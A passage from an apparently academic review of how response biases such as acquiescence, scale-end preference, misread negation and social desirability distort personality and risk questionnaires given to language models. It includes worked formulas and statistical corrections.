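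On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one choice task. People were less consistent than the models on the first group of instruments but more consistent on the balanced ones.

The response model explains this pattern. Recoding leaves the covariance of two items with the same keying at T + B and turns that of two items with opposite keying into T − B. For a scale of k items with a share p of reverse-keyed ones, averaging over all the pairs gives:

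average covariance = T + B × (k × (1 − 2p)² − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The trait contributes the same amount regardless of keying. The bias contributes less as p approaches one half, and its contribution is slightly negative on a balanced scale.

The table applies this formula to a 20-item scale. Each item has a variance of 1, of which trait and bias together account for 0.60 and noise for the rest. Bias makes up 85% of that 0.60 in one column, roughly as in the models, and 15% in the other, which is near the top of the human range.

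| Reverse-keyed items out of 20 | Average correlation, 85% bias | Average correlation, 15% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

With only forward-keyed items, the two groups look identical. Two reverse-keyed items are enough to separate them, and with ten the correlation almost disappears in the group that differs mainly in bias. The formula also predicts a slight decline in the other group. This effect may explain part of the human gradient, although Meyer and colleagues mention that reverse-keyed items may also be somewhat less valid in people.

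Alpha can turn negative because the bias cancels out of the total score on a balanced scale. In the earlier example with ten items and an alpha of −1.11, half of each item's variance came from bias and half from noise. If each item has a variance of 1, the total of ten unrelated items would have a variance of 10. With five items of each keying, the bias adds to half of the recoded answers and subtracts from the other half, so only the noise is left and the total has a variance of 5. Alpha is negative whenever the total varies less than it would if the items were unrelated.

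Very little trait variance is enough to prevent a negative alpha. On a balanced scale, alpha is negative only if T is smaller than B ÷ (k − 1), so the bias share must exceed 90% for ten items and 98% for sixty. A negative alpha therefore suggests that the models hardly differ in the trait. In the last row of the table, alpha is still 0.57 even though the bias share is 85%, so a positive alpha on a balanced scale does not show that the trait outweighs the bias.

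The correlation of −0.95 is less certain than its confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 implies. The same models answered all the instruments, and some instruments are parts of the same questionnaire, so the 29 data points are not independent. Instruments with different keying also differ in content, but this problem does not affect the correlation between forward and reverse means, which compares items that measure the same trait.

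### Ten ways of asking

The researchers repeated the reliability analysis under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether the answer scale was in normal or reversed order, and whether they used the model's written answer or its internal scores for the answer options. Some conditions placed a real person's earlier answers in the conversation and recorded how the model would continue. The correlation between keying and consistency ranged from −0.83 to −0.95. In each condition, it differed by no more than 0.09 between the smaller and larger models.

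Reversing the answer scale for every item does not remove the problem. A model that favours the right-hand option may then favour "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", but this still affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, but did not test this.

The researchers ran these checks only on the open-weight models. They tested the proprietary models only in the main condition, so it is unclear whether those models would show the same lean with the options in a different order or with earlier items shown.

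### Risk tasks with labelled options

The same reasoning applies to choices between gambles. Suppose a task offers a safe option labelled A and a risky option labelled B. A respondent who chooses B may be willing to take risks, or may tend to choose B whatever it offers. A second problem in which A is the risky option acts as a reverse-keyed item. It separates the two explanations, because a risk-taker would switch to A.

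If a model chooses B 80% of the time regardless of which option is risky, it will appear to take risks 80% of the time in a task where B is always the risky option, and 20% of the time in a task where A always is. If each option is risky in half the problems, the model will appear to take risks 50% of the time.

Meyer and colleagues found no advantage in using behavioural tasks, which some researchers prefer because they record choices instead of self-descriptions. The tasks followed the same gradient as the questionnaires, and the models' responses became inconsistent when the keying was balanced. The models were also more biased on risk (0.51 on the study's index) than on personality (0.30) across the instruments where both keyings could be compared. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more material about personality tests than about risk measures.

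The tasks provide less evidence than the questionnaires because the main comparison includes only three tasks. In one, called decisions from description, the keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern would choose the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses. Because the labels for the safe and risky options also switch between gains and losses, the model would choose the same label throughout and appear to have a label bias. The lottery task differed slightly between people and models, because the researchers randomised the order of the options for people but kept it fixed for the models.

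### Profiles that change with the items

Response bias also changes the profile that a researcher reports for an individual model. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on 14 instruments, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed items. According to the response model, the two scores differ by twice the bias.

Each model's average bias across these instruments ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.99 on the study's index. The mean was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones, and even the Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 models had noticeably different profiles depending on which items were used. The figure for people was 0.09, but this again describes the average person, so it understates how much an individual's two profiles would differ.

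A researcher could exploit this to produce almost any profile. Suppose a model has a bias of +0.8 and would otherwise score 3, the midpoint, on every trait. If the researcher measures conscientiousness with forward-keyed items and neuroticism with reverse-keyed items, the model scores 3.8 on conscientiousness and 2.2 on neuroticism, and looks diligent and calm. If the researcher switches the keying for both traits, it looks careless and anxious.

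The researchers also found that the direction and size of a model's bias were stable within a questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires or between questionnaires and tasks. A bias estimate from one instrument may therefore not be suitable for correcting a model's scores on another.

### Forced answers at temperature zero

Temperature zero makes the results easy to reproduce, but it can exaggerate a slight preference. If a model assigns a 51% probability to answering 4 and 49% to answering 2 on every item, it always answers 4 at temperature zero, which gives a bias of +1. Sampling many answers in proportion to their probabilities would give an average of 3.02 and a bias of almost zero. Meyer and colleagues consider it implausible that sampling would change their results substantially. The conditions that used the models' internal scores partly support this view, since the gradient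 also appeared there. Repeating the main analysis with sampled answers would settle the question.

The restriction to valid answers may matter more, because it prevented the open-weight models from declining an item. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine deployed models and recorded when a model gave no valid answer even after repeated attempts. The overall rate was 13% of items, and it ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 27% for items about emotional stability and below 4% for items about social dominance or harming others.

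Some of these missing answers were refusals or formatting errors, while others probably reflect questions that make little sense for a computer program. A model that has to pick a number for such an item may fall back on the position or label of the options, much as early researchers thought acquiescence worked in people. Researchers could test this by letting a model decline items, then comparing its bias on the items it declined with its bias on the rest. But having to pick a number cannot be the whole explanation, because the proprietary models answered in ordinary text and still showed some bias.

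### Models that are alike, or models without the trait

The bias share measures how much of the variation between models comes from bias, so a high share does not mean that an individual model lacks the trait. Suppose training has made four models almost equally agreeable. Two have a true agreeableness of 4.4 and two of 4.6, and in each pair one has a bias of −0.3 and the other +0.3. The variance of the trait is 0.01 and the variance of the bias is 0.09, so the bias share is 90%. Yet all four models score between 4.1 and 4.9 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so each is clearly agreeable.

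Zierahn and colleagues provide some evidence that training makes models alike. Differences between their 244 models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that it moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If all developers push their models in the same direction, T will be small even when the models' traits are far from the midpoint.

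Meyer and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the estimated traits in their panel cluster near the midpoint on all of the Big Five, whereas the four models in the example would cluster around 4.5. This clustering is better evidence than the bias share for their claim that the profiles are largely artefacts. But a model that gives every item the same answer has an estimated trait of exactly 3, and a model that answers at random will be close to 3 too. A panel with many weak models will therefore have a cluster at the midpoint even if the stronger models have distinct traits.

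Shao and colleagues found a different pattern in their nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.5 models. Most scored relatively high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and their profiles were similar across five repeated runs. This consistency alone does not rule out response bias, which is also consistent within a questionnaire. However, a uniform lean towards agreement or disagreement cannot explain high scores on both openness and emotional stability. On the 50-item questionnaire, eight of the ten items for emotional stability are reverse-keyed, but only three of the ten for openness are, so a lean towards agreement would raise the openness score and lower the one for emotional stability, and a lean towards disagreement would do the opposite.

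This result also warrants caution because many answers about emotional stability were missing, and the instructions told the models how to apply the items to an AI and included safety constraints, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The two studies can still both be right, since small open-weight models may have little beyond response bias, while the leading proprietary models may have recognisable profiles with some bias added.

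The response model can be used to check this for an individual language model. The language model's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores will fall on the same side of the midpoint if its estimated trait is further from the midpoint than the size of its bias. With a bias of +0.4, a model with an agreeableness of 4.2 has scores of 4.6 and 3.8, both above the midpoint, but a model with an agreeableness of 3.2 has scores of 3.6 and 2.8, which fall on opposite sides. Publishing each model's trait estimate and bias would be more useful than publishing a single bias share for the whole panel.

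What counts as bias in this model may also depend partly on item content. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1.0, so the answers included random variation. They reduced each questionnaire to one score and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores. An item about emotional overwhelm correlated positively with this component, and one about loneliness correlated negatively. If the models had differed only in a general tendency to choose high numbers, every item would have correlated with it in the same direction.

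Three raters judged the content of 300 items. Models at one end of the component endorsed statements about inner experience more and socially desirable statements less. Six properties of the items, including these two, explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component. The rest could come from other influences, including response bias.

A language model trained to deny having feelings could also appear to have a response bias in Meyer and colleagues' analysis. It might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", because both describe someone with feelings. The response model would count this as a lean towards disagreement, even though the content of the items caused it. If this happens, the language model's estimated bias should be larger for items about feelings than for items about observable behaviour, such as keeping things tidy.

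## Whether the bias is agreement: yes-or-no questions, negation and social desirability

A model that answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" may be agreeing with whatever it reads. Or it may prefer the number 4, misread one of the statements, or treat both as desirable things to say. The response model does not distinguish these causes, because it counts as bias anything that moves the answers to both kinds of item in the same direction. Experiments with yes-or-no questions, negated statements and reworded questionnaires help separate them.

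### Testing for agreement with yes-or-no questions

Survey researchers can detect acquiescence by asking for the same judgement in two ways. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "Is the weather good?" and "Is the weather good or bad?". Only the first question suggests a particular answer. If more people answer "good" to the first question than to the second, some of them are agreeing with the suggestion. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in people.

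Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, applied this method to nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They used 2,578 pairs of questions to test for five response biases known from human surveys, and 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence. One question asked whether the respondent was more a sharer or a receiver of news on social media. The reworded version began "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer" and offered the answers yes and no. A model that tends to agree should choose "yes" in the second version more often than "sharer" in the first. The rewording changed the models' answers, but not in a consistent direction.

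Braun objected that 176 questions were too few and that the new wording was ambiguous. A question that begins "wouldn't you say" or "don't you agree" pushes toward a particular answer, and it is not always clear whether "yes" means agreement. His own study used about 38,000 question variations and five newer models: two Llama 3 models, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o. The models had to classify legal texts, for example by deciding whether a contract clause was valid or void. Of these texts, 3,394 were in English, 755 in German and 3,453 in Polish.

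Each text appeared with five different questions. The neutral one named both options, as in "valid" or "void". The others asked for a yes or no:

- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question, which doesn't name the second option, 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. For four of the five models, Braun also reported more "no" answers to the "disagree" question, where "no" means that the clause is valid. He concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

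The "disagree" result depends on an unsuitable comparison. Braun compared the 1,390 times Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to this question with the 479 times it chose the second option in the neutral version. But "no" here corresponds to the first option, which the model chose 2,915 times in the neutral version. Compared with that number, its "no" answers fell by more than half. The other four models' "no" answers also fell.

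The "agree" and "disagree" questions are also opposite items, so they can show a lean toward "yes" or "no" without a neutral baseline. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions for each text, so half of its combined answers are "yes". Braun's published counts give the following shares.

| Share of "yes" answers to the two questions | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
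| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English and all five do so in Polish, while the German results are mixed. Some of the surplus could be misreading, since a model that reads "disagree" as "agree" would also give the same answer to both questions. But misreading cannot explain the whole surplus for Llama-3.3-70B, which answered "yes" to the "agree" question for 1,289 English texts. It should then have answered "yes" to the "disagree" question 2,105 times if it always read the question correctly, 1,289 times if it always misread it, and somewhere in between if it sometimes misread it. The actual number was 3,125. The same calculation rules out misreading as the whole explanation for Mistral,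 but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma.

One possible explanation for the increase in "no" answers from the neutral to the plain yes-or-no question is that the neutral question was itself biased. It always named the same option first, so a model that favours the first option would choose it too often. Braun's accuracy figures partly support this, because the plain yes-or-no question increased the number of correct "no" answers by 20% to 181%, depending on the model. However, it also increased the number of incorrect "no" answers, so the models did not simply become more accurate.

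His criticism of the earlier study is better supported. In English, all five models answered "no" to "Don't you agree" less often than to "Do you agree", by about 4 to 8 percentage points. A study that uses only the negative form would therefore overestimate how readily models agree with a plain question.

### A default answer that differs between models

Questions with a known correct answer make it easier to distinguish a bias toward one answer from an opinion. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short reasoning problems involving words such as "probably", "might" and "must". If someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but not that they are certain to be. They asked about each conclusion in an affirmative form, such as "Is it true that", and in a negated form, such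 as "Is it false that", which reverses the correct answer.

There are therefore four kinds of question. "Yes" is correct for valid conclusions in the affirmative form and for invalid conclusions in the negated form, and "no" is correct for the other two. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over the two kinds with the same correct answer and took the difference:

answer bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct

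A model that always answers "yes" has an answer bias of +1, and one that always answers "no" has a bias of −1. Using both affirmative and negated questions keeps poor reasoning from being counted as a bias toward either answer. A model that wrongly treats a conclusion as valid will answer "yes" to the affirmative question and "no" to the negated one. Both answers are wrong, but the errors cancel out in the difference.

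Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The answer bias ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. The direction could differ even within a family, as in Qwen 3, where the bias was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Neither a general tendency to agree nor a general preference for "no" would produce this pattern.

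The index can still mislead for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 had an answer bias of −0.25, which more likely reflects difficulty with negated questions about invalid conclusions than a moderate preference for "no". On affirmative questions, it was correct 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no". The negative value comes from the negated questions, especially those about invalid conclusions, which it answered correctly only 25% of the time.

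Default answers seem to matter most when a problem is hard. On the easiest problem, inferring "might" from "probably", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes". On the hardest, the models had to judge whether two events will probably both happen if each is probable, which does not follow; 13 leaned towards "yes" and 16 towards "no". Many models apparently fell back on a habitual answer when the content gave them little guidance, as Cronbach's weaker students did when they guessed "true".

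The same may happen with personality items that make little sense for a computer program. But the comparison is limited because Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, used only English, and counted the first word of the reply as the answer. A model that reasons before answering may depend less on its default answer.

### Scale ends and training on human feedback

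The models also leaned in both directions on the IPIP-NEO-300, where Meyer and colleagues estimated biases above and below zero. They use this result to argue against sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the cause. Developers often train models on human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree. Meyer and colleagues reason that this would push all models towards agreement, but some models in their panel lean towards disagreement.

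Sühr and colleagues proposed such a cause for the agree bias in their three models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also mentions agreement learned from human feedback as a possible reason for endorsing an item, but it distinguishes sycophancy, which is directed at a user, from acquiescence, in which a model endorses contradictory statements. "I am an extrovert" is not the user's opinion, so a model can agree with it without flattering anyone. Training might still produce both, if a model that learns to agree with users becomes more likely to agree in general.

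Biases on both sides of zero show that training towards agreement cannot be the whole explanation, but they do not exclude it as a contributing cause. We can write each model's bias as a sum:

bias = common shift + the model's own deviation

If training shifts every model by +0.3 and the models' own deviations range from −0.8 to +0.8, the resulting biases range from −0.5 to +1.1, so some models lean towards disagreement even though training has moved all of them towards agreement. A shift that every model shares does not change the variance of the bias, so the large share of variance that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias is not evidence for or against such a shift. The average bias across models is more informative, but it could be positive for reasons unrelated to feedback.

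A better test would compare base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, with their post-trained versions. If human feedback causes the agreement, bias should rise after post-training in most pairs. Where developers publish intermediate versions, most of the rise should come at the feedback stage rather than during earlier training on example answers. If the base model already has the same bias, its original training text is the more likely source. If post-training moves some models towards agreement and others towards disagreement, the effect depends on the details of each developer's training.

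Tjuatja and colleagues tested three such pairs, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes. Their score is positive when rewording a question moves a model towards agreement. From base to chat, it rose from −11.9 to 1.9 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 7.3 to 11.1 in the 70-billion one, but hardly changed in the 7-billion one (1.9 to 1.1). These results are consistent with an effect of post-training, but they are weak evidence because the pairs come from one model family and the question wording is ambiguous. Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models and recommend that future work include base models.

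A base model may continue the questionnaire instead of answering it, so researchers comparing it with a post-trained model could measure the probability that each model assigns to the answer options. They would also have to test both models in the same plain format, so that they do not mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of training.

A preference for one end of the scale is a different matter from agreement, and reversing the scale can separate the two. Suppose a model has a preference for agreement, a, and a preference for high numbers, s. In the normal order, 5 means "strongly agree", so both preferences raise the model's agreement. In the reversed order, 5 means "strongly disagree", and the preference for high numbers works against agreement. With bias measured towards agreement in both cases:

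- bias in the normal order = a + s
- bias in the reversed order = a − s

Half the sum of the biases in the normal and reversed orders is the model's preference for agreement, and half the difference is its preference for high numbers. For example, a model with a bias of +0.6 in the normal order and −0.4 in the reversed order has a preference of only +0.1 for agreement and +0.5 for high numbers. Calling that model acquiescent would be wrong, even though it agreed with nearly everything in the normal order.

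Meyer and colleagues ran both orders, but for this comparison they report only the relation between keying and internal consistency, which either preference would produce. Comparing each model's signed bias across the two orders would distinguish the two preferences. Until someone does so, "response bias" describes what the study measured more accurately than "acquiescence".

### Misread negations

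Language models handle negation unreliably. A model that overlooks the "not" in "I do not fulfill tasks I commit to" gives this item the same answer as its forward-keyed counterpart, agreeing with both if it rates itself as conscientious and disagreeing with both if it rates itself as careless.

Misreading can therefore create an apparent bias in a model that has no preference for any answer. Let t be the distance of the trait from the midpoint, and n the share of reverse-keyed items that the model reads as their opposite. Ignoring noise and true bias:

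- forward mean = midpoint + t
- raw reverse mean = midpoint − t × (1 − 2n)

Suppose a language model's true trait score is t points above the midpoint of the scale (negative if below), and it misreads a share n of the reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed. Half the sum of its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means, minus the midpoint, is n × t, which is the bias estimate under the response model. Half the difference between the means is t × (1 − n), so the estimated trait is too close to the midpoint. On a five-point scale, a language model with a conscientiousness of 4 that misreads 40% of the reverse-keyed items has means of 4.0 and 2.8, which give an estimated bias of +0.4 and an estimated trait of 3.6. If its conscientiousness were 2, the estimated bias would be −0.4. The estimated biases therefore fall on both sides of zero, as they do in Meyer and colleagues' panel.

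Misreading alone makes the two means correlate positively only if models misread more than half of the reverse-keyed items on average. If they misread all of them, the estimated traits are exactly at the midpoint and the real differences between models appear entirely as bias. The observed pattern is similar enough to this that misreading needs to be checked directly.

Meyer and colleagues recalculated the correlations without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The values for the five traits changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, and all of them remained clearly positive. The Barratt scale, a questionnaire about impulsiveness in their risk set, showed the same relation between keying and consistency, although only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation.

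Given these results, overlooked "nots" probably don't explain most of the bias on this questionnaire, but the models may still have misunderstood the remaining items. A small model may not connect "I keep my cool" with worrying, for example, and then its answers to the two items will not be opposite even though neither contains a "not".

Negation has a larger effect in yes-or-no questions. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it invalid to conclude that" with logically identical versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6% with "not", and 25 of the 29 models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

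An accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the model was systematically giving the opposite answer rather than guessing. In everyday English, people often use "Is it not correct that he is coming?" to ask for confirmation, and "yes" then means that he is coming. The model may have followed this convention rather than overlooked the negation. Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, and Braun criticised the same one in "don't you agree".

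But negation does not explain the models' default answers. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy on whichever answer, "yes" or "no", it did worse on, using only affirmative questions. The results correlated at 0.90 with those from all questions, and the most biased models still performed worst.

The lesson has limited relevance to questionnaires, because a statement such as "I do not fulfill tasks I commit to" is not a request for confirmation. But a researcher who turns personality items into questions like "Aren't you organised?" would introduce an ambiguity.

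### Socially desirable answers

Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes the respondent look good. Unlike acquiescence, it depends on the item's content. A respondent who wants to look conscientious agrees with "I like order" and disagrees with "I leave a mess in my room".

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models that developers have long since replaced. To test for social desirability bias, they varied how many questions a model saw at once. When GPT-4 received 20 questions in a prompt instead of one, its average score rose by 0.77 points on openness, 0.96 on conscientiousness, 0.73 on extraversion and 0.77 on agreeableness. It fell by 0.85 on neuroticism, the only trait that people generally consider undesirable. The average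 change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

The researchers think the models behaved differently because they recognised a personality test. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Seeing more questions could also have changed the scores for other reasons, for instance by encouraging the model to answer consistently. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and showed it only one question. Its scores again moved in the desirable direction, by about as much as when it saw five questions without being told. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which suggests that the models were not just repeating memorised answers.

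To test whether acquiescence could explain the changes, the researchers rewrote the questionnaire twice, once with every item forward-keyed and once with every item reverse-keyed. As GPT-4 received more questions, its recoded scores moved in the desirable direction in both versions, by an average of 0.76 points in the first and 0.37 in the second. If the model had simply agreed more with every statement, the scores would have moved in opposite directions in the two versions, so acquiescence cannot be the whole cause.

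The difference between 0.76 and 0.37 could mean that seeing more questions also made GPT-4 agree more. Call the desirable change d and the increase in agreement a. On a desirable trait, the change is d + a with forward-keyed items and d − a with reverse-keyed ones. On neuroticism the two are the other way round. Averaging the size of the change over four desirable traits and one undesirable one gives:

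- all items forward-keyed: d + 0.6 × a = 0.76
- all items reverse-keyed: d − 0.6 × a = 0.37

The solution is a change of about 0.57 points toward desirable answers and an increase in agreement of about 0.33. But this calculation assumes that GPT-4 understood the rewritten items, which Salecha and colleagues had reversed by adding negations. If GPT-4 misread about a quarter of them, the change would fall from 0.76 to about 0.37 without any increase in agreement. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 gave desirable answers, but it cannot show how much acquiescence there was as well.

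### Why balanced keying leaves desirability in the score

Adding desirability to the response model shows why it is hard to detect. Let d now be the strength of a respondent's tendency to give desirable answers, and let the appeal of an item be +1 if agreeing with it looks good and −1 if agreeing looks bad:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + appeal × d + noise

On a conscientiousness scale, agreeing with a forward-keyed item usually looks good and agreeing with a reverse-keyed one looks bad. The appeal of each item is therefore the same as its key. On a neuroticism scale, it is the opposite of the key. If we write u for the direction of the trait, with +1 for a desirable trait and −1 for an undesirable one, then appeal = u × key. Substituting this into the model gives:

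answer = midpoint + key × (trait + u × d − midpoint) + bias + noise

Desirability has moved inside the brackets with the trait, and both now change sign with the keying. For a scale with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the score becomes:

score = trait + u × d + bias × (1 − 2p)

With balanced keying, the last term disappears, but u × d remains. For example, a model might have a true score of 3 on both conscientiousness and neuroticism, a desirability tendency of 0.8 and a response bias of +0.5. On balanced scales, it would score 3.8 on conscientiousness and 2.2 on neuroticism. Once the researcher corrects for the response bias, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items give the same score for each trait, so the usual check for acquiescence does not detect the effect of desirability.

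Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability cannot explain the response bias in their panel because it would appear as differences in the trait. The variance they do not attribute to bias may therefore still include differences in how strongly models favour desirable answers.

Their argument holds for scales whose two ends differ in desirability, but not for every scale. On a test of risk-taking, a respondent may find it attractive to agree with both "I enjoy new adventures" and "I think carefully before I act". The first is forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed, but both have an appeal of +1. The respondent's answers to both then rise together, as they would with acquiescence.

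More generally, suppose that the average appeal is F for the forward-keyed items and R for the reverse-keyed ones. The contribution of desirability divides as follows:

- added to the estimated trait: d × (F − R) ÷ 2
- added to the estimated bias: d × (F + R) ÷ 2

The desirability effect is attributed entirely to the trait when F = +1 and R = −1, as on a typical conscientiousness scale, and entirely to the bias when F = R = +1. Most real scales will fall between these cases. This could partly explain why Meyer and colleagues found more bias on risk measures than on personality measures, although they did not report the item desirability ratings needed to test it.

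Researchers could collect ratings of how socially desirable each item is and check whether they predict a model's answers among items with the same keying. If a model agrees more with flattering items than with neutral ones, among both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed items, a uniform lean towards agreement cannot explain the difference. Removing desirability from the score itself requires questions in which the respondent chooses between equally flattering statements.

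## Balanced keying and statistical correction for acquiescence

Acquiescence bias is easier to remove from a score than social desirability bias. Acquiescence raises scores on forward-keyed items and, after recoding, lowers them on reverse-keyed items. Researchers can therefore use one kind of item to offset the bias in the other, either when they design the scale or when they analyse the answers.

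### Balancing and weighting

On a balanced scale, the bias cancels for each respondent separately, whatever its size or direction, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate it.

On an unbalanced scale, an ordinary average gives too much weight to the more numerous kind of item. The half-difference estimator from the response model avoids this because it is equivalent to averaging the forward-keyed and the recoded reverse-keyed answers separately, then weighting the two averages equally. Suppose a model with a trait of 3.5 and a bias of +0.5 answers seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items. Its forward mean is 4.0 and its recoded reverse mean is 3.0. The ordinary average is 3.7, but the average of the two means is 3.5, the true value.

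Equal weighting makes the score noisier. With f forward-keyed and r reverse-keyed items, the corrected score is as precise as that of a balanced scale with 4 × f × r ÷ (f + r) items. For seven and three, this is 8.4 items, so the loss is small. For nine and one, it is only 3.6 items, and the single reverse-keyed item, including any oddity in its wording, determines half of the score. The formula gives zero for a scale without reverse-keyed items, which cannot be corrected.

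Subtracting each respondent's estimated bias from their raw answers before recoding gives the same score, and is closely related to ipsatization.

### Adding the bias to a factor model

A correct total does not make the individual answers correct. Each one still contains the bias, which continues to distort the correlations between items, and with them alpha and the factor loadings. To correct these as well, analysts add an acquiescence factor to the model:

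answer = item average + loading × trait + bias + noise

Here the trait and the bias are measured from their averages across respondents. The analyst leaves the answers unrecoded, so the trait loadings should be positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. The bias has a loading of 1 on every item. Statisticians call this a random-intercept model, because each respondent has their own starting level, and the content of the items moves their answers up or down from there. The software estimates the trait loadings, the variance of the bias and the noise. (Sühr and colleagues' acquiescence factor, which did not converge, had free loadings instead.)

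The ten-item example from the section on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 shows how to separate the two factors. In its first row, items with the same keying correlated at 0.45 and items with opposite keying at −0.35. In the response model, these correlations equal T + B and B − T, where T is the variance of the trait and B that of the bias. Half their sum is 0.05, which is B, and half their difference is 0.40, which is T. If every item were forward-keyed, the analyst would have only the first value, and no factor model could separate trait from bias, because any division of 0.45 between them would fit equally well.

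Savalei and Falk (2014), in *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared this model with two alternatives on balanced scales that measure a single trait. One alternative used ipsatization, and the other was an exploratory factor analysis with target rotation, which rotates the axes to match the analyst's expected pattern of loadings as closely as possible. They also tried a one-factor model that ignored acquiescence.

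The model with equal acquiescence loadings recovered the trait loadings best overall and remained accurate when its assumptions did not hold. The two alternatives worked well when their assumptions held strictly. Ignoring acquiescence did surprisingly little harm unless it was very strong.

That last result is not reassuring about language models, because bias dominates the differences between models in Meyer and colleagues' panel. When acquiescence is strong, the choice of rotation matters too. *Awareness is bliss*, a study of exploratory factor analysis, found that on balanced scales, leaving out a strong acquiescence factor biased the loadings, and so did extracting it and then rotating to simple structure, as varimax does. Target rotation avoided biasing the loadings. In the earlier example with equally strong trait and bias, varimax produced what looked like two unrelated traits, each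 with loadings of 0.75 on half the items. A target with opposite signs for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would have kept one trait factor, with loadings of +0.53 and −0.53, and one bias factor, with a loading of +0.53 on every item.

The half-difference estimator works for a single respondent, so it is the more practical correction for one language model or a panel of a few dozen. A factor model needs many respondents and becomes useful with hundreds of models or persona prompts, or when researchers want to study the loadings themselves.

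### When the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items attract the same bias. If they do not, the score on a balanced scale is:

score = trait + (bias on forward-keyed items − bias on reverse-keyed items) ÷ 2

A model with a bias of +0.2 on forward-keyed items and +0.8 on reverse-keyed items would score 0.3 points too low. Such a difference is plausible because reverse-keyed items are often more confusing, and Primi and colleagues describe a widely held view that people rely more on their habitual way of answering when an item confuses them.

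The factor model usually also assumes that the bias is independent of the trait. The textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias* warns that this may not hold and recommends checking it in each analysis. An individual's score does not depend on this assumption, because the bias cancels whether or not it is related to the trait. The loadings do depend on it. If C is the covariance between trait and bias, the covariances between raw answers become:

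- two forward-keyed items: T + B + 2C
- two reverse-keyed items: T + B − 2C
- one of each: B − T

Suppose the trait variance T is 0.40, the bias variance B is 0.05 and the covariance C between trait and bias is 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The covariance is then 0.55 between two forward-keyed items, 0.35 between two reverse-keyed items and −0.35 between one of each. A model that sets C to zero can reproduce all three values exactly, but only by giving the forward-keyed items trait loadings of 0.71 and the reverse-keyed items loadings of −0.55, when the true loadings are 0.63 and −0.63. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the reverse-keyed items were poorer measures of the trait.

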